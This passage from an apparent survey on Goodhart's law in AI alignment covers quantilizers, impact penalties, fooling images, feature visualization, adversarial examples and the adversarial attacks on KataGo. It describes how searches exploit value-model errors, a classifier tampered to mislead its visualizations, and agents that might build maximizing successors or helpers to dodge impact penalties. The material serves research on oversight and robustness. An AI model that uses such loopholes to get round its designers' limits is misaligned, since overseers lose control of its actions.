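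In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a pessimistic agent that maximizes expected reward under the worst model in a set of world-models, and that can hand any decision to a human mentor. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause kinds of events that have never happened before, and that in the long run its performance at least approaches the mentor's. The proof assumes that the agent's class of models includes the true one, and the agent is an idealization that nobody can compute.

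If the agent's probabilities were right, maximizing the average over plausible value functions, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, would be better than limiting optimization. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, therefore bases the case for limited optimization on the possibility that the agent's beliefs are mistaken, which would make its expected value just another proxy.

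A quantilizer is also a worst-case method. If all we know about the true value function is that it never exceeds $U$ and falls short of it by at most $k$ on average under the base distribution, then a quantilizer with a suitable $q$ has the highest guaranteed value. A commenter on Gillen's post argues that almost any way of restraining an optimizer is optimal for some worst-case problem, so what matters is whether the problem matches the errors that designers fear.

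### Penalties on side effects

Impact penalties leave the value model alone and charge the agent for changing the world too much. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent has a list of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i \left| A_i(a) - A_i(\varnothing) \right|,$$

where $A_i(a)$ is how well it could pursue auxiliary goal $i$ after taking the action, and $A_i(\varnothing)$ how well it could do so after doing nothing. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that seizes a power station becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal, so it pays a large penalty even if nobody thought to forbid it.

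The method assumes that catastrophes change what the agent is able to do, but some harms may not, such as a well-written lie that ruins somebody's life. The agent might also build a helper that does the damage while the agent's own abilities stay about the same. Unlike the quantilizer, the formula gives no general bound on harm, and setting $\lambda$ too high stops the agent from doing anything useful.

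Gillen sees impact measures as treating a particularly bad symptom of Goodhart's law, and limited optimization as treating the cause. The two could work together, since a quantilizer's guarantee doesn't identify which base actions are harmful, and an impact penalty could rank some of the harmful ones lower.

### Gillen's case for a larger target

A small average error in the value model limits how wrong the model can be about the options a quantilizer picks, but it guarantees nothing for a maximizer, as the previous section showed. If the value model is wrong by $\delta$ on average under the base distribution, its average error on the options that the quantilizer picks is at most $\delta/q$. In the example with 10,000 options, $\delta$ is about 0.01. The options picked by a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ have an average score of 0.95, so their average true value must be at least 0.85, and the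 actual average is almost exactly that.

Gillen argues that soft optimization, which deliberately stops short of the maximum, makes it easier to build a good enough value model, because many models that would be disastrous to maximize are adequate for a weaker search. He proposes that designers measure the model's reliability on ordinary options and use the result to set $q$.

A quantilizer is much less vulnerable than a maximizer to the spiked value models of Cross and colleagues, which can pass any random test. Suppose a model has an error larger than $\alpha$ on at most one option in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer that uses the test distribution as its base then picks such an option at most once in 10,000 choices, however badly the spike would mislead a maximizer. Designers could confirm the one-in-a-million rate with about three million random checks, which is laborious but possible for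 some tasks. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as a way forward.

Gillen also expects uncertainty about values to be easier to learn than the values themselves. A simple rule might be enough, such as uncertainty that increases with an option's distance from the training examples. Designers could then give an agent one task, with good and bad demonstrations, without having to foresee every terrible way of completing it.

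His method needs a reliable upper limit on the average error, and the theoretical limits for neural networks are loose. He cites one that puts a digit classifier's error below about 16%, when its actual error is about 1.8%. If the limit is nine times too high, $q$ must be nine times as large to give the same guarantee. Testing on held-out examples gives tighter figures, as long as the examples come from the base distribution the agent will use.

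Training might also miss the intended distribution. The target of KL-penalized training is the tilted distribution, and Gillen suggests choosing the reward so that this target is approximately a quantilizer. But a trained model that always picks one option with 1% probability under the target is only 4.6 nats from the target, and it picks that option 100 times as often as it should. Being close to a quantilizer in KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained model satisfies the quantilizer's bound.

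### Usefulness, competition and stability

A quantilizer can do little that its base distribution never does. Gillen roughly equates a 0.001-quantilizer of human actions with the best person in a thousand, but warns against relying much on the comparison. If an ordinary attempt at a task succeeds with probability $s$, then $q$ must be about as small as $s$ for success to be likely. The chance of disaster is then at most about $d/s$, where $d$ is the base probability of disaster. If only one attempt in a trillion succeeds, this limit is informative only if disasters are even rarer.

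Gillen's answer is to aim for modest tasks, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematical problem, and to use the agent as an assistant in alignment research. MIRI adds that designers could require low impact only within a restricted domain, which would leave the agent freer elsewhere. These replies are reasonable for work at which skilled people sometimes succeed, but they don't help much with problems far beyond human ability, where a very powerful optimizer is most appealing.

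Competition makes the limit hard to keep. A developer can always get a little more out of the system by lowering $q$, and a commenter on Gillen's post observes that each step adds little risk, so nobody may notice the threshold until after crossing it. Gillen replies that developers will be less tempted to adjust $q$ if a measurement determines it, but he concedes that they will still be tempted to bypass the limit. A cautious developer can use the measurement to decide when to stop, but the mathematics can't prevent a less cautious rival from ignoring it.

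Gillen acknowledges that a quantilizer might create a maximizer as its successor or modify itself into one. His best guess at a remedy is to use attainable utility preservation to penalize policies that gain far more power than a quantilizer should. That brings back the loophole in which a helper holds the power on the agent's behalf. A commenter on the post claims that quantilizing agents can be stable and refers to work by Alex Appel that was not yet public.

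Even if every successor is a quantilizer, their behaviour can drift away from that of people. If each one takes its predecessor's behaviour as its base distribution, three generations with $q = 0.01$ can make a disaster a million times as likely as it was for people. Gillen expects that the first such system would have to help find a more permanent solution to alignment before anyone builds a more powerful system.

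## What maximizing an image classifier produces

The theorems don't establish what a strong search finds in a trained value model. Image classifiers are the simplest case to examine. A classifier learns concepts such as "dog" from labelled photographs and scores any new image for each concept. If a search maximizes the "dog" score, the score serves as the value model, and the true value is whether the picture shows a dog. People can judge this at a glance, so the errors the search exploits are easy to see. The experiment covers only the argument's claims about errors and search, because no agent acts on the picture and a bad picture harms nobody.

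### Climbing a class score

Researchers call this kind of search activation maximization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) relates it to a neuroscience method in which experimenters look for the stimuli that make a particular brain cell fire strongly. In a classifier, the search can maximize the activation of an internal unit or the output for one class.

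*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) applies the gradient ascent from the first section to pixels. The procedure starts from random pixel values between 0 and 1 and adjusts them to increase the logarithm of $p_c$, the probability that the classifier gives to the target class $c$. After each step it clips the pixels to their valid range, and it stops once $p_c$ passes a threshold.

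To get $p_c$, the classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for every class $k$ and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}.$$

The classifier's probabilities depend only on the gaps between raw scores. With 1,000 classes, an image gets 99.99% for "dog" once its raw dog score is about 16 points above each of the others, even if all the scores are low. The formula has no output for "none of these". High confidence on a meaningless image is therefore partly a result of using the classifier for something it wasn't trained to do. It was trained to tell photographs of one class from photographs of another. Reward models, which also learn only from comparisons, have a similar limitation.

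### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested how bad the results could get with two networks that were standard at the time. LeNet reads handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%. AlexNet sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and its first guess is wrong 42.6% of the time.

Most of the searches used evolution instead of gradients. The program keeps the best image found so far for every class, randomly changes one of them, and saves the result for any class where it beats the current best. In one version, the changes affect individual pixels. In the other, each image comes from a small formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour, which makes symmetry and repetition easy to produce.

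On LeNet, both versions reached 99.99% confidence for every digit, with images that look nothing like digits. The results on AlexNet varied more:

| Images | AlexNet's median confidence |
|---|---|
| Real photographs, correctly classified | 86.7% |
| Real photographs, misclassified | 33.7% |
| Evolved pixel by pixel, 20,000 generations | 21.6% |
| Evolved as patterns, 5,000 generations | 88.1% |

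People could not recognize the evolved patterns, but AlexNet classified them with about the same confidence as photographs it got right. Pixel-by-pixel evolution failed on most classes, but gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence. Pixel-by-pixel evolution was therefore too weak a search to find most of the high-scoring images, and its failures are not evidence that AlexNet is reliable on static.

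Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable pictures. People on a website called Picbreeder had already used the same kind of formula to breed images that both humans and AlexNet could identify, by choosing which ones survived. When the researchers selected images by AlexNet's score instead, the results usually kept only fragments of the target, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or orange against blue for a starfish. Many of the images repeated a fragment many times, and removing some copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly. The researchers' leading explanation is that a classifier needs only the features that separate one class from another, so the region of possible images it assigns to a class can be far larger than the region that photographs of that class occupy.

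"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also reports attempts to repair the networks by adding a class for fooling images and retraining. This failed on LeNet, where evolution still found new fooling images with a median confidence of 99.15% after up to 14 rounds of retraining, with such images making up about a quarter of the training set. On AlexNet, a single round cut the median confidence of newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%.

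The AlexNet result offers limited reassurance. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images in the new class, so it had learned to detect the style of the evolved patterns, including recognizable ones. The researchers tested it only against more patterns of the same kind, and a different search might have fooled it. Its error rate on the original photographs was still 42.6%, so accuracy on ordinary images did not reflect the large change in how easily this search could exploit the network.

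Scoring images by the average confidence of three networks with different designs helped somewhat, but evolution still reached 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. These networks are now very old, but the effect is not limited to them. *SPOOF* (2025) got high confidence from several classifiers on almost empty images, using a simple program that changes a few pixels and keeps the changes that raise the score.

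### DeepDream and feature visualization

Other researchers wanted to use the same search to find out what a network had learned, so they needed images that people could interpret. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described starting from noise and changing the image to raise the network's score for "banana". They reported that this "doesn't work very well" by itself, but does work if the image must have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels.

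Their best-known experiment starts from a photograph and has no target class. The search picks a layer of the network and strengthens whatever activity the photograph already causes there. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, the objective is $\sum_i a_i(x)^2$, whose gradient is

$$2 \sum_i a_i(x)\, \nabla_x a_i(x).$$

The units that already respond most strongly therefore count most in the next step. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird becomes more like a bird, the bird units respond more strongly, and eventually a detailed bird appears in the sky. The network had trained mostly on pictures of animals, so it tended to fill the clouds with animals. The same three researchers released the code two weeks later in *DeepDream* (2015), which gave the technique its usual name.

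Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, turned such experiments into a systematic method for studying the units inside a network. They found that without constraints the search produces "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of fine, meaningless patterns. Some of what the unit detects may show up if the search runs long enough, but the noise still dominates. They do not fully understand the cause, but they suspect the layers that shrink an image as it passes through the network, because these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

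### What each constraint removes

Most remedies subtract a penalty from the score. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the general form,

$$\max_x \; L(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $L$ is the score, $R$ measures some unwanted property of the image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*SALVE* (2025) uses two common penalties. The first penalizes the squared size of the pixel values, which discourages extreme colours. The second, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages static and abrupt changes. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues point out that these methods also remove real edges, because they cannot distinguish noise from other fine detail.

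Another approach is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. A pattern that raises the score only when every pixel is in exactly the right place then stops working, while a dog's face stays recognizable after it moves a few pixels. Olah and colleagues found that even small changes are very effective. Their procedure shifts the image by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8, rotates it by up to five degrees and resizes it by up to 5%.

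A newer method breaks the image down into waves of different widths, fixes the strength of each wave, and searches only over where the crests fall. This prevents the search from filling the image with an unnatural amount of fine detail, but does not guarantee a realistic scene, because waves with natural strengths and random positions add up to a cloudy texture. Stronger constraints use a learned model of real images and produce the most lifelike pictures. Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the learned model.

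The network gave the recognizable images lower scores than the images made without constraints. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on large pixel values to their gradient search, average confidence fell from 99.99% to 98.6% and the images became easier to recognize. With more blurring, some became clearer still, but confidence for many classes never reached 99%.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of KL divergence. It looks for the distribution of images that is closest to natural images while reaching a given average activation. The solution is the tilted distribution from the first section, with natural images as the base. Pushing the activation too high moves the images towards noise, while staying too close to the base gives generic pictures that reveal little about the unit.

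Researchers tried many constraints, looked at the results and kept the ones that produced good pictures. The success of feature visualization therefore depended on human judgement as well as on the constraints. To constrain a search over plans in the same way, people would need to recognize a good plan as easily as they recognize a picture of a dog.

### Whether visualizations reflect ordinary behaviour

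Even a readable picture may be a poor guide to how a network handles photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show anything. The researchers added a small circuit to a standard ImageNet classifier, with one unit that distinguishes natural images from the synthetic ones that appear during a search. The circuit passes on the response of, say, the feather unit when the image is natural, and the response of another unit, or of a filter that matches the *Mona Lisa*, when it is synthetic. A search on the "feather" output then produces a picture without feathers, though the network still recognizes feathers in photographs. Changing every class this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

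This is a working example of the kind of value model that Cross and colleagues constructed on paper, which is accurate on nearly every test but has its maximum in the wrong place. The example required deliberate tampering, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered network. They generated a visualization for each class using the 2017 method with its constraints, then compared the activity it caused in each layer with the activity caused by real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity from a class's visualization was only about as similar to the activity from photographs of that class as the activity from photographs of unrelated classes was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

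The search had therefore found images that produce the same output as photographs, but mostly through different processing in the network. This fits the pattern of extremal Goodhart, but the comparison covered only one network and one visualization method. A synthetic picture can also differ from a photograph in texture and colour without being a bad picture of the class.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest outputs and the images that produce them is not enough to predict the output for any other image, or even to tell whether it will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The theorem rules out a guarantee that visualizations are reliable for arbitrary networks, but it does not show how often they mislead in practice.

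### Training the classifier against small changes

Constraining the search is one way to get recognizable pictures. Another is to train the classifier differently and leave the search almost unconstrained. Adversarial training, the usual method, replaces each training image with the slightly altered version that the network finds hardest. Where ordinary training minimizes the average loss, adversarial training minimizes

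$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y)\right],$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\delta$ is a change too small for people to notice.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximized the class scores of robust classifiers and got recognizable animals and objects, without using blurring, random shifts or a learned model of images. The search started from blurry random images with the average colours and layout of the target class, and it could move only a limited distance from them. That distance was still about 13 times the largest change used in training the ImageNet classifier, so the benefits of the training extended far beyond the range it covered.

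A likely reason is that ordinary training only loosely constrains a classifier's gradients. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores, so the loss and accuracy don't change either. But the gradient of each raw score changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which could be anything. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites this freedom as a reason to guide image generators with adversarially trained classifiers, whose gradients tend to match features that people can see. The argument is incomplete, because searches that maximize a probability instead of a raw score also produce noise, and $g$ has no effect on them.

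These results count against a simple version of the worry, that a strong search on any learned concept ends in nonsense. Here the concept had improved enough for the search to produce sensible pictures. But the classifier needed training on worst-case inputs, which is designed to change its gradients in a way that adding more ordinary photographs is not.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Recognizable pictures can also come from models without any adversarial training. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and can score how well a picture fits any phrase. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they wrote the image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from a single block of colour up to 224 by 224 pixels:

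$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}(P_r)\Big).$$

The search adjusts all the components $P_r$ at once. It also randomly shifts the image, adds noise, and averages the gradients of three CLIP models. After 100 steps, it produces a coherent picture of, for instance, a volcanic eruption in Iceland.

The formula changes the path of the search but excludes almost no images, because the finest component alone can represent practically any image. Nearly every component can contribute to a broad, smooth change, while only the finest ones can contribute to a pattern of single pixels, so the same gradient moves the image much further in smooth directions. The search therefore tends to reach a natural-looking picture before it reaches noise. Olah and colleagues got a similar effect by rescaling the steps for coarse and fine detail, and noted that this does not move the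 maxima.

Fort and Whitaker tested how much each part of their method contributed. Adjusting the pixels directly produced the usual noise. Using random changes and three models produced some structure, but the picture became coherent only when they added multiple resolutions. They conclude that fooling images may result from searches that ignore the structure of natural images rather than from a basic limitation of the models.

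The experiment shows that an ordinary model can contain much more information about what things look like than the fooling images suggested. But the same models also gave high scores to noise, so their errors remained. The method avoids those errors without correcting them, and nobody has a full theory of why it works. Some CLIP models produced poor pictures for no obvious reason.

### Recognizable is not the same as correct

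Once the noise is gone, other errors become visible. CLIP gives a high score to a picture that contains the written name of its intended subject. After seeing the search spell out the prompt, Fort and Whitaker had to penalize resemblance to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop it. They added another penalty after seeing several pictures stacked on top of each other. Natural-looking detail did not prevent either problem. Writing, for example, is common in real photographs.

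Mordvintsev and colleagues found that the dumbbell images generated from their network included a muscular arm, perhaps because the network had never seen a dumbbell without one. Adversarial training does not solve this problem. Santurkar and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier that distinguished horses from zebras to turn zebras into horses, but the search changed the background instead of the animal. The classifier seemed to have associated "horse" with blue sky. People can see this feature, and it may well have separated the two sets of photographs, but maximizing it does not produce a horse.

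Automatic quality measures can hide such errors. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently. The ImageNet pictures from Santurkar and colleagues scored 259 on it, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. On a different measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, they scored 36.0 (lower is better), far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers explain that their pictures are "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to raise the confidence of other classifiers too. The second classifier shared some of the first one's errors, so it was not an independent check.

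*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) searched for the errors that remain in robust classifiers. It paired the classifiers, gave each a different target class, and looked for images that both would confidently assign to their own target, so that at least one had to be wrong. A model of natural images kept the search to fairly realistic pictures. People labelled the images consistently, but individual classifiers mostly agreed with them no more often than chance. This shows that a search can still find confident mistakes when the classifiers are robustly trained and the search is limited to fairly realistic images. It does not measure how often the classifiers are wrong about ordinary photographs, because the search looked for disagreement.

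## How far exploited value models resemble adversarial examples

The searches in the previous section could produce any image. A better-known kind starts with a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and changes it only slightly. If the classifier then mislabels it, the altered photograph is an adversarial example. Alignment researchers often compare the options that a strong search finds in a value model to adversarial examples. If the comparison is sound, more than a decade of research on classifiers is also evidence about how value models fail and how hard they are to repair.

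### Small changes that fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l.$$

For every image they tried, on every network, researchers found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. After changes like these, for instance, AlexNet labelled a series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich".

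Random changes of similar size have little effect. On a small network that reads digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused an error on every training image, while random noise of 0.1 caused none. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training images, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

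### Rival explanations

The best-known early explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and a search may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The best it can do is raise every pixel with a positive weight and lower every pixel with a negative one. The score then rises by

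$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Random changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, random changes typically move the score by only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a coordinated change moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one.

This is enough to raise the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a simple linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers design them to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. Training a digit network on attacked images cut its error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training it on images with random noise added left the rate at 86% to 90%.

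*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples directly. Along the line from an image to its adversarial version, the network switched from one linear formula to another many times, and more often than along a random line. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation. The result rules out a strictly linear account, but a function can change slope often and still increase fairly steadily.

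Another explanation is that the cause lies in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that people don't use. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f$ is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if this average turns negative once an adversary can alter each image slightly. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a model for using such features.

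To test this, the researchers altered photographs just enough for a classifier to mislabel them, for example a dog as a cat, and used the wrong labels in a new training set. The new set looked mislabelled to people. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly sorted 63.3% of ordinary photographs into ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognize real cats.

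Ilyas and colleagues concede that adversarial examples can also have other causes. They mention some that Preetum Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network can't learn anything general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are useful features in any real sense.

A third, more recent explanation is based on superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A concept $i$ with strength $a_i$ and direction $f_i$ then adds $a_i \langle f_i, f_j \rangle$ to the apparent strength of concept $j$, whose direction is $f_j$. Ordinary inputs activate few concepts at once, so the total of these contributions stays small, but an attacker can make it large by activating many concepts that overlap with the same target. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features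 in Superposition* (2025) notes that the classifier ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. On a real image classifier, they could measure overlap only indirectly and could not change it, so the evidence there is weaker.

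They also write that no explanation for adversarial examples is widely accepted. Theorists are still working out how common the weakness is, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that most networks of a standard design have it.

### What the explanations predict for value models

Near-linear behaviour can turn many tiny errors into a large one. Suppose true value depends mostly on one quantity $s$, while each of 10,000 minor details $d_i$ does a little harm, and the value model mistakes these harms for benefits:

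$$V = s - 0.001 \sum_i d_i, \qquad U = s + 0.001 \sum_i d_i.$$

If all these quantities vary independently among ordinary options with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between $U$ and $V$ is 0.98. But a search that raises every quantity by 1 increases the score by 11 and lowers true value by 9.

The example assumes that the value model is wrong in a harmful direction about most of the details. If the details didn't matter, the same search would raise true value by 1, and the rest of the score would reflect no true value. The example also assumes that the search can change everything at once. If the total squared change were limited, the search would put almost all of it into $s$, and true value would rise.

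If the account by Ilyas and colleagues is right, a reward model would learn anything that predicts people's choices, such as a confident tone, whether or not people would endorse it as a reason for their choice. More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm the pattern. A second reward model trained on similar data would probably learn it too, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that an answer is good.

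If a value model represents features in superposition, a plan that combines many individually harmless elements in a strange way might register as something valuable. Gorton and Lewis also expect that reducing the overlap between features reduces how much a network can represent. If so, a robust value model would have to be larger or less accurate on ordinary options.

### Where the comparison may fail

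With both exploited value models and adversarial examples, a search adjusts many variables at once and reaches inputs that rarely appear in ordinary data, so high average accuracy gives little protection. The digit network that failed on every attacked image misread only 1.64% of ordinary test images. The two cases also differ, and not all of the differences make value models safer.

An attacker changes a photograph only slightly so that the correct label stays the same, and any new label is therefore wrong. A planner can choose any option it can reach. This gives it access to more errors, but true value also varies between options, so a high score may be correct. Adversarial examples show that errors exist close to ordinary inputs, but they don't show whether the highest-scoring option overall is one of those errors. The fooling images in the previous section are a closer parallel.

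The attacker can also follow the gradient and set every pixel exactly. An agent has much coarser control over the physical world, where random disturbances may destroy an effect that depends on every detail being right. This is less reassuring if the agent scores plans before acting on them, because it can then query its value model as often as it likes. If the score depends on the description of a plan, physical disturbances can't stop a bad plan from scoring well.

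Another difference is that an attack on a classifier searches for errors, while a planner searches for high scores. The planner therefore picks a plan with an erroneous score only when that score is higher than the best accurate one.

Finally, tests of classifiers count all wrong labels equally, so confusing two breeds of dog is as bad as confusing a dog with a truck. Errors in a value model can do almost no harm or destroy almost everything of value. Adversarial examples therefore support the claim that learned value models contain errors a search can find, but they are little evidence of how much harm those errors would do.

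### The Go studies

Most of these differences don't apply to attacks on programs that play the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest public Go program when the studies began, has a neural network that estimates the probability of winning from any position. It chooses moves by searching possible continuations and evaluating them with this network, which serves as a learned value model.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights or gradients and could make only legal moves. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

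The attacker loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive loss. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Unlike an adversarial pattern of pixels, this weakness can be exploited without getting every detail exactly right.

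KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but it recovered after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. One alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

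| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Attack positions in training, until May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Attack positions in training, until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

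Every defence in the table still lost often to an attacker trained against it, but the attackers had different amounts of training, so the results don't show which defence is best. After nine rounds, the defender won nearly all its games against the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, beat it 81% of the time at 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions per move, the same attacker won only 4% of the time.

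Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that the defences increased the compute needed for new attacks but didn't prevent them. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the network's defence didn't carry over from one variation to another.

These results show that a value model can be good enough for superhuman play and still contain an error that loses the game. They are weaker evidence that an AI's own planning would lead it to such errors, because an opponent steered KataGo towards this one. KataGo's own search uses the same value model on every move, and normally makes the program stronger. More search made the attack less successful, but even searching 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, didn't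 stop it.

Search should help in Go because the program knows the rules exactly and every line of play ends in a definite win or loss that can correct an estimate. Training also adjusts KataGo's value model to the results of games that its own search produced. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and remove the weaknesses that are easy to discover, leaving those that only a different kind of search reaches. An agent in the real world could learn from its mistakes this way only if it and the people around it survived them.

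### Whether brains share the weakness

If human judgement could withstand this kind of search, it would show that a learned evaluator can be robust, and people could dependably check an AI's plans. Image changes that fool ordinary networks have very little effect on people, but they do have some. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two almost identical versions of a picture, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by an average of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. No colour value in these pictures had changed by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255.

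Adversarially trained networks find changes that affect people much more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs and showed people each result for a fifth of a second. At the largest changes they focused on, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When they targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. It took changes about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as the networks'.

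It isn't clear that these answers are mistakes. If the search adds recognizable bird features to a picture of a dog, "bird" is a reasonable answer, and the only standard for what a picture looks like is how people see it.

Experiments on brain cells are harder to dismiss this way, but they are less direct evidence about judgement. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked the responses of neurons in primate visual systems and found the neurons about as susceptible as adversarially trained artificial networks. Veerabadran and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who fitted a network to face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter images. The altered images affected both monkeys and people as predicted, although the changes were easy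 to see. A strong response from one neuron doesn't mean the animal is fooled, since its behaviour depends on many neurons.

Psychologists also disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate the labels machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, even ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, made easier by the limited choice of answers. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance.

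This evidence is about what people see in pictures and doesn't test how they judge plans. It is still a reason not to assume that human approval is a check no search could exploit.

### Whether safety requires adversarial robustness

A company that runs a public chatbot has to protect it against users who try to make it misbehave. Alignment researchers disagree about whether a powerful system needs the same protection when nobody is attacking it.

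Some people think the adversarial framing is a mistake. They argue that a system that looks for ways around its own safety properties has already gone badly wrong, so designing for that case assumes the failure that designers should have prevented. A chatbot has many weaknesses, but it doesn't seek out the situations that trigger them, and most users never encounter them.

The usual reply, which is also the argument behind Goodhart's Curse, is that even without hostile intent, a thorough search will return a harmful plan that the value model badly overrates. The agent rates this plan as the best available, and only the people who trained the agent would call it an exploit.

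Sceptics object that this only shows that a planner could exploit errors in its values. Suppose an agent has learned to value diamonds, and its concept of a diamond is right in ordinary cases but also covers a certain kind of fake. Training rewarded the agent for ways of thinking that led to real diamonds, and never for looking for gaps in its concept. So it may go on making real diamonds, even though a fake would score just as well.

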